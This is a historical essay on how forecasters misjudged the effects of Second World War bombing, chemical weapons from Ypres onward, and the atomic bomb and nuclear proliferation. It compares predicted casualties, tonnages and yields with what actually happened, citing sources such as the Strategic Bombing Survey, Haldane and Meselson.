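The Allies eventually dropped bombs at the rate Portal had asked for. His plan implied 450,000 tons in six months, and in the second half of 1944 British and American aircraft dropped 481,400 tons on Germany. The comparison is rough, because crews aimed many of those bombs at oil plants and railways and Germany had three years to prepare. But Germany fought on until May 1945, when Allied armies had overrun most of the country.

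### German output and morale

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) produced the most thorough early assessment of the campaign. Its civilian and military staff followed the armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders. They found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft fire and the tight formations crews flew for protection against fighters all made the bombing less accurate.

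German arms production roughly tripled after early 1942, while the bombing grew heavier. The German air force accepted 15,596 new aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, even though Allied bombers hit every known aircraft factory in Germany early that year. Rising output does not prove that bombing failed, since output might have risen faster without it. The Survey therefore examined production in ten bombed cities. Production there usually recovered substantially within a few weeks, partly because most factories stood on the edges of cities, away from the worst damage. The Survey concluded that British raids on cities before autumn 1944 had no substantial effect on German war production.

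The American attack on ball bearings failed for related reasons. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around Schweinfurt, and planners correctly assumed that war industry needed bearings. The first raid, in August 1943, helped cut production at Schweinfurt to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second raid, in October, and did not return for four months. In that time the Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings and moved production elsewhere. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

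Germany could absorb such losses because many factories ran only one shift a day and had spare machines. Machine tools also often survived even when the roof above them was destroyed. Allied planners had poor information about the German economy and underestimated how quickly it could recover. But they overestimated the resilience of the electricity system, which they spared because they believed Germany could switch power between regions. German officials privately feared that the Allies would discover how vulnerable it was.

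Bombing lowered German morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey thought they would have voted to end the war well before the surrender. But they had no vote, the police watched them closely, and most kept going to work. The hope of a quick collapse was not absurd. After the destruction of Hamburg in 1943, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end.

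### Oil, railways and the cost of defence

Bombing became more effective in 1944, when American long-range fighters began to escort the bombers all the way to their targets and destroyed much of the German fighter force. Attacks on synthetic oil plants cut their output from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. Repair crews had Leuna, the largest plant, partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and the Allies had to attack it 22 times, with 18,328 tons of bombs, to hold its average production to 9 percent of capacity. The fuel shortage grounded trainee pilots, and early in 1945 it immobilised 1,200 tanks massed against the Russians on the Vistula.

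Railway traffic collapsed too. Germany loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week of August 1944 but only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal could no longer reach the factories, and the Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy. It judged Allied air power as a whole "decisive in the war in Western Europe", although the German armies were overrun before the economic collapse had its full effect at the front.

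Historians who defend the campaign add that output figures leave out the resources Germany used to protect itself. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairing and dispersing the oil plants. The air force put more of its production into fighters, and the fighters and heavy guns that guarded German cities could not be used at the fronts in Russia and France. This is a sound objection to judging the bombing by arms output alone, but it is weaker for the early years, when the economy had enough slack to make such diversions with little loss elsewhere.

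Wang finds broad agreement among historians that bombing achieved little before 1942, but less agreement about the rest of the campaign. Richard Overy counts the whole offensive among the decisive elements of the Allied victory. Tami Davis Biddle argues that it did not achieve what its most outspoken advocates had claimed it would. The two positions are compatible, because those advocates had expected bombing to make a long land campaign unnecessary, not just to contribute to victory.

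### Deaths per ton, from London to Tokyo

Death rates from bombing varied widely from place to place. The table covers the Blitz (the German raids on Britain in 1940 and 1941) and three of the deadliest attacks on German and Japanese cities.

| Attack | Tons of bombs | Deaths | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blitz, 1940 and 1941 | about 58,000 | about 45,000 | 0.8 |
| Hamburg, July and early August 1943 | about 8,500 | 34,000 to 43,000 | 4 to 5 |
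| Dresden, February 1945 | about 3,900 | 22,700 to 25,000 | about 6 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,667 | 84,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 60 |

Only the British death toll is fairly reliable. For Hamburg, the Survey repeated German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead, which would give 7 to 12 deaths per ton, but later estimates are lower. Nazi propaganda put the toll at Dresden near 200,000, and historians took decades to settle on a figure of at most 25,000. The lower figure for Tokyo is a police count, and some estimates exceed 100,000. The Hamburg row also averages several raids, but most of the victims died on one night, when about 2,300 tons of bombs started a firestorm. The rate for that night was probably above ten deaths per ton.

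The prewar British rate of 50 casualties per ton included the injured. The Survey put the casualties of the Tokyo raid at about 185,000, or 111 per ton. The police count, which included about 41,000 injured, gives 75 per ton. Both figures exceed the British rate. Deaths alone reached 50 per ton, while the Air Staff had expected about 17.

The Air Staff had based its rate mostly on high explosive dropped on London, whereas the Americans burned Tokyo with incendiaries. In German cities incendiaries were four to five times as destructive, ton for ton, as high explosive, and Tokyo's crowded wooden houses burned far more easily than German ones. Because Japan had few night fighters and poor anti-aircraft guns, the bombers could fly at about 7,000 feet instead of 30,000 and carry more bombs. They dropped all their bombs on a few densely populated districts in one night and burned 15 square miles.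 Germany had built concrete bunkers, but Japan had run short of steel and cement, and many families sheltered in holes covered with bamboo and earth.

Few other raids came close. Lübeck was also old, timbered and poorly defended when the RAF burned much of it in March 1942, but the roughly 300 tons of bombs dropped there killed 312 people. Over the whole war, bombing in Germany caused about 0.8 casualties per ton, according to the Survey's figures, which it regarded as minimums. In Japan the average was about 2.6, excluding the first Tokyo fire raid and the two atomic bombs.

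Using the Tokyo raid's casualty rate per ton to predict the effects of later raids would have repeated the Air Staff's mistake. At that rate, 111 casualties per ton, the 42,700 tons that American aircraft dropped on Japan in July 1945 would have killed or injured 4.7 million people, almost six times the total for the entire air campaign, including the atomic bombs. The Tokyo raid had caught people by surprise and burned the most crowded districts. By the end of the war, about 8.5 million people had left the cities, and firebreaks gave those who stayed a way to escape the flames. A later raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 people.

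The forecast of physical destruction was therefore premature for some conditions. Twenty-one years after the Air Staff chose its casualty rate, a different kind of bomb exceeded that rate in a poorly defended wooden city. But over the whole Blitz, bombing killed only about a twentieth of the 17 people per ton that the Air Staff had expected in crowded areas.

### Why Japan surrendered

Japan surrendered five months after the Tokyo raid, and historians still disagree about why. Some give most weight to the atomic bombs, others to the Soviet entry into the war on 9 August 1945, and others to the naval blockade and conventional bombing. The Survey thought it pointless to single out one cause, but concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any planned invasion.

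Nobody can test that claim, and the Survey's staff were not neutral about it. In June 1945 some of them had advised that bombing and blockade could force a surrender without invasion. The blockade also makes it hard to isolate the effect of bombing. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40 or 50 percent below its peak by August 1945, and many of the refineries the bombers destroyed had already run out of oil.

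The evidence on panic is clearer. Interwar theorists had expected terrified civilians to force their government to give in, but that did not happen in Germany or Japan, even under far heavier bombing than Britain had endured. Just before the surrender, 68 percent of Japanese civilians believed their country could not win, and more than half of these mainly blamed air attacks other than the atomic bombs. They still obeyed the government, and the Survey thought most would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered them to continue. Japan's Supreme War Direction Council was split three to three over the terms of surrender, both before and after the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, until the Emperor decided for peace. The leaders knew they could no longer protect the population, and this influenced the decision.

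## Poison gas: from Ypres to a war in which the armies held it back

Between the wars, many people expected bombers to drop poison gas, and the British government taught the public about gas before it said much about explosives or fire. Both sides had large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but the main powers in Europe did not use it in battle or on each other's cities. Forecasters were wrong to expect gas raids, but it is harder to tell whether they were also wrong about what such raids would do, and most of the evidence comes from the First World War.

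### Ypres and Loos

The military historian Simon Jones estimates in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015) that chemical weapons had about half a million victims in that war. The first were French soldiers north of Ypres, in Belgium, where German troops released 150 tonnes of chlorine into the wind on 22 April 1915. The defenders had no masks, and most ran. By nightfall the Germans had advanced two and a half miles, the largest gain since trench warfare began, but they lacked the troops to go further. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) reports that the German command had limited faith in the weapon and had planned no large attack to follow it.

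The Allies had expected even less of gas. British and Indian troops did not notice an irritant the Germans fired at them in October 1914, and the tear gas they fired at the Russians in January 1915 did not vaporise in the cold. When at least two German deserters described the coming attack in detail, the Allies assumed it would achieve as little as the earlier ones.

Afterwards Allied propaganda reported 5,000 dead, a figure that people still repeat. Jones thinks an exact count is impossible but estimates between 800 and 1,400 deaths, and the Germans reported finding few bodies. Fitzgerald gives more than 1,000 killed and about 4,000 wounded, so the figure of 5,000 may have started as a count of all casualties.

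The Germans also believed that the Allies could not make enough gas to reply, but the British released chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres. The wind was wrong, and more than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases. Seven of them died, and there were no reports of German deaths from the gas.

### How deadly gas was

Fitzgerald puts the war's gas casualties at more than 1.3 million, including about 90,000 deaths. On these figures, about 7 percent of gas casualties died, and gas caused roughly 1 percent of the war's nine to ten million deaths. J. B. S. Haldane (1925), a biochemist who had tested early gas masks on himself and served in the trenches as an infantry officer, wrote in *Callinicus* that shells killed about one in three of the men they hit. He also gave death rates for different gases. The table combines his figures with others from the war.

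| Weapon and victims | Casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gases, all armies | 1.3 million | 90,000 | 7% |
| All gases, Russian army | 475,000 | 56,000 | 12% |
| Chlorine and phosgene clouds, British army | at least 20,000 | at least 5,000 | at least 25% |
| Mustard gas, British army | 150,000 | under 4,000 | about 2.5% |
| Mustard gas, civilians at Armentières, July 1917 | 675 | 86 | 13% |
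| Shells | – | – | about 33% |

The Russian figures, which historians dispute, come from the journalist James Brooke (2013) and make up more than 60 percent of the deaths. Outside Russia, about 4 percent of gas casualties died. Jones estimates 18,000 deaths among half a million victims for the whole war. His count of victims is close to the 496,000 that 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* lists for France, Germany, Britain and the United States alone, so he may have left Russia out. The encyclopedia calls all such data "inherently inaccurate". By any of these counts, a gas casualty was far more likely to survive than a man hit by a shell.

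Masks were much of the reason gas became less effective after the first attack at Ypres. In the following month, the Germans released chlorine nine more times against soldiers with wet pads over their mouths, and gained only a few short lengths of trench. From autumn 1916 the British army issued the small box respirator, a face mask joined by a hose to a box of filters, and within five months every British soldier at the front had one. Soldiers practised putting on their masks as regularly as they practised with their rifles.

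Masks gave only partial protection against mustard gas, an oily liquid that evaporates slowly, because it also blisters the skin. The Germans first used it in July 1917, firing 50,000 shells into Ypres in one night. British clearing stations admitted 2,143 men, of whom 95 died, so the Germans fired more than 500 shells for each death. But they reported that the British guns were almost silent for the next two days.

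Training mattered even against mustard gas. The biochemist Matthew Meselson (1990) points out in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* that most British and American mustard casualties had put their masks on too late or taken them off too soon. He also compares German ammunition records with British casualties for 1917 and 1918, and finds that gas caused about as many casualties per shell as high explosive. Gas was therefore a usable weapon, but it had no clear advantage over high explosive. Germany was the only country with mustard gas for most of its last year and a half of fighting, but this had no evident effect on the course of any battle. The British official history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

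One wartime forecast about gas was fairly accurate. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme, is said to have warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it was certain to win within a year, because by then the Allies would have their own. The Allies had it by 1918, and American factories were preparing to make far more than Germany could cope with.

### Halsbury's forty tons

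The best-known Briton to predict gas raids was the second Earl of Halsbury, a barrister who had helped plan the bombing of Germany in the First World War. In 1926 he published *1944*, a novel in which Soviet aircraft gas London and leave only a few survivors, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Halsbury, Earl of*. He made the same prediction outside fiction, saying that gas could destroy the population of London and its surroundings in two or three days, according to Evening Post's *Future Warfare* (January 1933).

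Halsbury had explained his reasoning to the House of Lords in July 1928, as Hansard (1928) records. He drew a triangle on the map from Chalk Farm to Clapham to the docks, and calculated that less than 2,000 tons of phosgene would make the air in it lethal up to a height of forty feet. He then turned to newer compounds of arsenic, which bombs would scatter as a fine smoke. A War Office medical manual stated that an ordinary person could tolerate one part of such a compound in fifty million parts of air for five minutes at most. Halsbury took one part in a million as the concentration for phosgene, so he divided by fifty:

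$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ tons}}{50} = 40 \text{ tons}$$

But the manual's figure was for irritation, and Halsbury treated it as a lethal dose. The compounds caused terrible pain and misery, but Haldane, who described these symptoms, noted that the large majority of victims recovered within 48 hours. By 1933 the newspaper reported Halsbury as claiming that nobody could live more than five minutes after breathing that concentration. The wording may be the reporter's, although Halsbury had told the Lords that one large bomb of such a compound would kill everyone between Regent's Park and the Thames.

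His calculation also assumed that the gas would spread evenly and stay where it was. Halsbury expected this objection and offered to multiply the forty tons by ten. J. A. Chamier of the Air League, which promoted British aviation, thought this far too little. In a letter that The Spectator printed as *Air Bombing* (1933), he accepted the forty tons but estimated that only a tenth of the bomb load would turn into gas, and that only a tenth of the gas would be concentrated enough to be dangerous. The attackers would then need to drop 4,000 tons of bombs at once, which would take 8,000 aircraft carrying half a ton each. In 1936 Halsbury told the Lords that ten aircraft could do it. Chamier had an interest too, because he wanted to protect civil aviation from controls demanded by alarmed people.

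### Haldane's defence of gas

Haldane subtitled his book *A Defence of Chemical Warfare* and argued that gas was more humane than explosives. He had found a similar scare calculation in which somebody misplaced a decimal point in a length and then cubed it. This made the volume wrong by a factor of a thousand, so ten aircraft appeared able to do what would take ten thousand.

Haldane based his own estimate on a German bombardment near Cambrai in March 1918. Over a few nights, the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into about twenty square miles, an area the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties, and the fifty men who died had all taken their masks off too soon. Haldane supposed that casualties in London might be ten times higher if the people had masks, which would mean about 500 deaths at the Cambrai death rate. He thought the same number of high-explosive shells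 would have killed tens of thousands and damaged nearly every house.

Most of the difference is due to houses. Explosives collapse them on the people inside or set them on fire, whereas a closed upstairs room with no fire in the grate keeps out most of the gas. Civilians can also leave a contaminated district, while soldiers have to stay. Haldane thought explosives would probably do more harm than gas even in a city where people had no masks, though he was less sure of this.

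He was right that bombers could destroy cities without gas, as they later did to Hamburg and Tokyo. His other predictions were less accurate. He thought armies would almost certainly use mustard gas to gain ground, advancing two or three miles a day behind tanks with filtered air. He also had "no doubt" that a gas attack from the air would cause major panic, and he urged the government to consider masks for Londoners. He admitted that, as a biochemist, he would become more important if gas warfare returned.

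### Masks for civilians

The government took up the idea of masks for civilians about ten years later. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that its Air Raid Precautions Department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas. In December 1936 the government's spokesman told the Lords that it would make more than thirty million masks and that output would reach half a million a week "very soon" (Hansard, 1936). According to *The Expected Attack*, workers were assembling 150,000 a week in January 1937. By the end of that year the government had 19.5 million filter containers in store.

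Officials focused on gas first partly because the government knew more about it. Its scientists had studied defence against gas for years, but it had refused to pay for research on explosive and incendiary bombs. Officials also thought it unwise to frighten people about dangers for which they could offer little protection, whereas every household could use a gas mask. Gas therefore received attention because a countermeasure was available as well as because it was dangerous. Churchill had warned in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack, but officials began to pay more attention to explosives and fire only after 1935.

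In 1938 the department assumed that gas would make up a quarter of the tonnage dropped. At the expected 700 tons a day, that is 175 tons of gas, more than four times the amount Halsbury thought would exterminate London. But the department called the use of gas "problematical", so for every service except the anti-gas ones, it planned as if explosives would replace the gas and make up three-quarters of the load. Its plans for rescue parties and hospitals therefore did not depend on whether the enemy used gas.

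Halsbury told the Lords that the masks would be as useless as bowler hats, because nobody could design a mask without knowing which gas the enemy would use. The spokesman replied that the filters, which contained charcoal and a pad to catch smoke, would stop every known gas. He added that an army of a million men does not die because someone fires a million bullets, and that air currents between buildings would break up a cloud of gas. Jones calls the masks not particularly good, but he agrees that aircraft could not have carried enough gas to produce high concentrations.

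The spokesman also predicted that these precautions would make a gas attack so unlikely to succeed that no country would attempt one. If so, the forecast of gas raids led to precautions that prevented them. The warnings certainly led to the masks, but it is much harder to show that Germany would have gassed London if Londoners had not had them.

### Why the main powers did not use gas

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why armies held back gas in the Second World War. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly promised to answer gas with gas, threatening massive attacks on or near cities. Meselson considers this explanation inadequate and gives more weight to the doubts of military staffs, who knew that enemy soldiers had good protection. In 1944 Churchill asked his planners whether gas would help against the German sites launching flying bombs at England. They replied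 that it was unlikely to be more effective than high explosive. Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded the German chemical troops, told British interrogators after the war that his side had not thought gas a useful weapon either. The British reply is better evidence because the planners wrote it while Churchill was considering using gas.

Meselson also observes that in every later war in which an army used gas, the forces it attacked lacked masks at first. This fits his view, but it fits the other explanation just as well, because most of those forces also had little or no gas with which to retaliate.

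Protection was probably the stronger deterrent to using gas on the battlefield, and fear of retaliation the stronger deterrent to using it on cities. Soldiers had masks, training and officers to make them wear the masks. Civilians were harder to protect because they included babies and invalids, and masks did nothing for the skin. Airminded's *When war does come* describes a 1936 article in which the writer Boyd Cable pointed out that no government intended to give its whole population protective suits against mustard gas. A gas raid on London or Berlin might well have caused great suffering, and each government knew that its own capital could be attacked in return.

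Gas was also inconvenient for an army on the move. In April 1942 an article in The New Republic argued that Germany had not used mustard gas because its advancing armies would have had to cross the ground they had contaminated. That is a good explanation for 1940 and 1941, but it doesn't explain why the Russians didn't contaminate the land they were leaving, which somewhat puzzled the article's writer. It also doesn't explain why Germany still didn't use gas once its own armies began to retreat.

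The same article predicted that the Axis would start using gas "very soon" and on an unprecedented scale. As support, it claimed that gas had caused about a quarter of all casualties in the First World War, which was roughly the proportion in American records. Meselson puts the figure at 3 percent for the Western Front as a whole, and he cites a 1926 American army study that attributed most of the recorded gas casualties to malingering.

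Some accounts stress the leaders' personal aversion to gas. Roosevelt condemned it publicly and promised not to use it first, which may have restrained the United States. People often mention that gas temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918, but his government murdered prisoners with it, so any scruple he had must have been very narrow. Churchill's record also fits this explanation poorly, since he was willing to consider using gas.

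German leaders may also have overestimated what the Allies had. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which are much deadlier than mustard gas, and factories made thousands of tons of one, tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents, but according to postwar German accounts, the industrial chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that they could probably make them. These accounts are weak evidence because they depend on what defeated officials later chose to say. If they are true, the threat of retaliation deterred Germany more than the Allies' actual weapons justified, though the Allies did have plenty of mustard gas.

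### People without protection

Governments kept using gas against people who could not protect themselves. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The Chinese government reported more than 800 Japanese gas attacks after the summer of 1938, most of them small. Gas was used in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in northern Iraq, and killed thousands of people.

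Meselson judged in 1990 that gas had only a minor effect on the outcome of the Iran-Iraq war, because it caused a very small fraction of Iran's battle casualties. He may be right about the war, but a weapon's military usefulness is a poor measure of what it can do to civilians. When Iraq's government attacked its own citizens with gas at Halabja, they had no masks and no way to retaliate.

The largest killing with gas took place in the extermination camps, where the Nazis used Zyklon B, a pesticide based on hydrogen cyanide, to kill more than a million people. That is over ten times the number that gas killed in the First World War. Haldane had dismissed gases of this kind as weapons because nobody could produce a lethal concentration of them in the open air. In a sealed gas chamber, there was no wind to disperse the gas, and the prisoners had no masks and could not escape. People who debated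 gas between the wars were concerned with enemy bombers and did not consider that a government might use it on people already in its power.

### A forecast that nobody tested

Forecasters expected an enemy to use gas against cities, and they estimated how many people would die if it did. The first forecast was wrong for the main European powers. No air force ever made a mass gas raid on a large city, so the number of people one would have killed remains uncertain, and the absence of such raids does not prove that Haldane was right and Halsbury wrong.

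Later estimates allow a rough check of these forecasts. Meselson estimates that in favourable weather, about five tons of mustard gas or one ton of the nerve agent sarin would cause heavy casualties among unprotected people in the open over one square kilometre. Haldane's twenty square miles of central London (about 52 square kilometres) would therefore take some 260 tons of mustard gas or 52 tons of sarin. Bad weather could multiply these amounts by ten or more. Halsbury told a meeting in December 1928 that 42 tons of mustard gas could wipe out London, according to the Otago Daily Times' *A Fearful Possibility* (1928). That figure was much too low, especially as most mustard casualties survive. But at the 175 tons of gas a day that officials assumed in 1938, bombers would have delivered the 260 tons in less than two days.

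Haldane was also optimistic because he expected civilians to leave contaminated districts quickly. At Armentières in 1917, however, many people, often elderly, could not or would not leave, and casualties there were about five times as likely to die as those in the British army. Halabja is further evidence that gas can kill many civilians without masks, although it was a small town and London had millions of closed rooms to shelter in.

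New gases were a further uncertainty. In the debate of December 1936, the government's spokesman dismissed "this bogey of the unknown gas" and said that British chemists did not believe anyone could find a useful war gas whose properties they did not already know. Later that month a German chemist, Gerhard Schrader, first made the nerve agent tabun while looking for insecticides. Halsbury was right that a new and much deadlier gas was possible, but he was probably wrong that it would make masks useless. A properly fitted mask keeps nerve agents out of the eyes and lungs if the wearer puts it on in time.

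## The atomic bomb and the spread of nuclear weapons

Forecasters erred in both directions about nuclear weapons. Before 1945, leading physicists doubted that anyone could put atomic energy to use, and the people who built the bomb underestimated its force. Later, politicians and intelligence analysts expected many more countries to build the bomb than did, and at least one prominent writer was certain that some of these bombs would soon go off.

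### Rutherford, Fermi and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and Rutherford was right to think them useless for producing power. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech, was annoyed by it, and soon thought of a different method. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, each of those could set off the same reaction in another atom, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and chemists in Berlin did not split uranium atoms until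 December 1938.

In 1939 Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had moved to New York, told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When pressed for a number, he said ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In December 1942 Fermi produced a sustained chain reaction in Chicago, in the world's first nuclear reactor.

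The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both use these stories to argue that experts' confident dismissals of a technology deserve little trust. A blog post replying to them, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that the examples are weaker than they look. Rutherford's remark prompted the discovery that refuted it, so the discovery was not already about to happen when he spoke. Ord himself mentions a suggestion that Rutherford foresaw a danger and was deliberately hiding it. Fermi's ten percent may have been a good estimate, since events given a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten. The post also objects that anyone looking for mistaken experts will find a few, even if experts are almost always right.

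Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One thought the Rutherford story helped Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have expected to inspire an idea by dismissing it. Another pointed out that Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one, and concluded that he must have lacked most of the information he needed. This reader added that "remote possibility" misleads listeners even if the speaker means ten percent.

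The objection about sampling is correct, so these stories cannot show how often experts are wrong, but they do show that the best-informed people in a field can misjudge what it will achieve within a few years. Fermi's estimate of "ten percent" was also much more useful than his phrase "remote possibility". The estimate would have given a government good reason to start preparing, while a government that heard only the phrase might have done nothing.

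### Too heavy for an aircraft

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, largely written by Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter said that one such bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port, but that it might well be too heavy to carry by air. Szilard was thinking of a bomb made from natural uranium, which would have required tons of material. The bomb that an American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima six years later weighed about four and a half tons.

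Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, found the way around this problem in March 1940. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. They calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction, and estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

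Their memorandum also forecast the effects of such a bomb well. They wrote that wind would carry radioactive material, which might kill people several miles away, and that no practical shelter could protect people on a large scale. They also wrote that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They thought the best defence against a German bomb would be to threaten retaliation with a similar one.

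But they greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed, because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 atoms split. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain the reaction, some eighty times their figure. The mistake made the bomb seem much easier to build than it was. It may also have helped start the work, since a government at war might have ignored a proposal that required 50 kilograms of a material nobody had yet separated in quantity.

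### The force of the explosion

The scientists at Los Alamos bet a dollar each on the yield of the first test, code-named Trinity. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons of TNT, and Edward Teller chose 45,000. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000. The actual yield was about 21,000 tons, seventy times Oppenheimer's guess, but a dollar bet is weak evidence of what he expected. The laboratory's best estimate was 4,000 tons.

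The designers had good reason to be unsure of the plutonium bomb's yield. Explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and an uneven squeeze would blow it apart before much of it had reacted. The uranium bomb was simpler and fired one piece of uranium into another. In May 1945 the committee choosing Japanese targets worked with estimates of 5,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT for the uranium bomb and 700 to 5,000 tons for the plutonium bomb.

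*The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions* (Malik, 1985) puts the uranium bomb at 15,000 tons and the plutonium bomb at 21,000. The forecast for the uranium bomb, the simpler of the two, was therefore about right. The Hiroshima yield took decades to establish, partly because faulty equipment ruined the film of the fireball. Earlier estimates ranged from 6,000 to 23,000 tons, and Malik still allowed for an error of 20 percent.

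Some senior officers did not expect the bomb to work. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Harry Truman that it would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

### How many people would die

The often-repeated claim that Oppenheimer expected the bomb to kill 20,000 people comes from *Atomic Quest*, a memoir that the physicist Arthur Compton published in 1956. Compton recalled that Oppenheimer gave this estimate at a meeting of government advisers on 31 May 1945, and that he assumed people would take shelter when the air raid began. The minutes of that meeting record what Oppenheimer said about the flash and the radiation but contain no estimate of deaths, so the evidence for the forecast is Compton's memory alone.

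*Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives a range of 90,000 to 160,000 deaths in Hiroshima, a city of about 345,000 people. If Compton remembered correctly, Oppenheimer's figure was too low by a factor of 4.5 to 8.

The assumption about shelter explains much of the error. Oppenheimer had apparently pictured the bomb arriving in a conventional raid, with enough aircraft to make people take cover. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The effects of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan* reports that sirens sounded an alert at 7:09 on the morning of the attack and the all-clear at 7:31. The bomb exploded at 8:15, when many people were outdoors. Wellerstein explains that the Japanese could not tell two or three bombers on an atomic mission from a routine weather or reconnaissance flight. The Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* found that tunnel shelters at Nagasaki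 protected the people inside from injury, except those near the entrance.

An early estimate by the US Army Air Forces, of about 100,000 deaths, was much closer. It appears to date from just after the attack, when photographs had shown about 60 percent of the city destroyed. If so, its makers only had to assume how many people had been in the ruined area and what share of them had died, without predicting the bomb's force or whether people would shelter from it. Truman seems to have accepted a similar figure. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, a cabinet member, Truman said on 10 August that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

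The death toll also depended heavily on the target. Wellerstein applied the death rates at different distances from the Hiroshima explosion to a 1940 map of Tokyo's population. He estimated that the same bomb would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people in one crowded district of Tokyo, and between 267,000 and 381,000 if it had exploded a kilometre to the north-west. The figures are rough because he could not allow for differences in buildings or the time of day.

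Britain's prewar forecast was based on casualties per ton, a ratio that would have been a poor guide to the atomic bomb too. At the Air Staff's rate of about 17 deaths per ton, the 15,000-ton explosion at Hiroshima would have killed about 250,000 people. The actual rate was between 6 and 11 deaths per ton. A single large explosion wastes much of its energy on places it has already destroyed, so doubling its force increases the area it wrecks by only about 60 percent.

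### Fallout

Frisch and Peierls had warned of radioactive dust in 1940, but planners at Los Alamos concentrated on blast and heat. Shortly before the Trinity test, two of the laboratory's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that dust from the explosion might endanger people downwind. The army then prepared to evacuate nearby residents. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, remained reluctant to believe bad news about radiation. When Japan reported that survivors were dying weeks after the attacks, he telephoned an army surgeon, who had no expertise in radiation, seeking confirmation that the reports were propaganda.

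The survivors' illness came mainly from radiation released in the explosions themselves. Both bombs exploded about 500 metres or more above the ground and threw up relatively little contaminated soil, so the attacks gave few people reason to worry about fallout.

The public learned of the danger in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on the surface at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. This error also led them to misjudge whom the test would harm. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat more than a hundred kilometres away, and one of the boat's crew died.

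### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

By the time of the Bikini test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons, and forecasters were starting to ask which countries would be next. In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). By then only France and China had joined the first three, for a total of five. If Kennedy meant countries with bombs, even his lowest figure was twice the actual number.

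In his better-known warning, at a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. For most of the 1970s there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which exploded a device in 1974 but called the test peaceful. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

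Kennedy was describing a possibility, though his remark is often quoted as a prediction. He said that the number would grow "unless we are successful" in negotiations to ban nuclear tests. A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a list of eight countries that might build the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, but only China and Israel within the decade. McNamara's memorandum also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, notes that Kennedy left out these differences when he spoke to the public.

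American intelligence agencies were less alarmed than Kennedy that year. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) describes a June 1963 estimate that examined eight countries closely but predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. That forecast was about right, though Kennedy's warning is better remembered.

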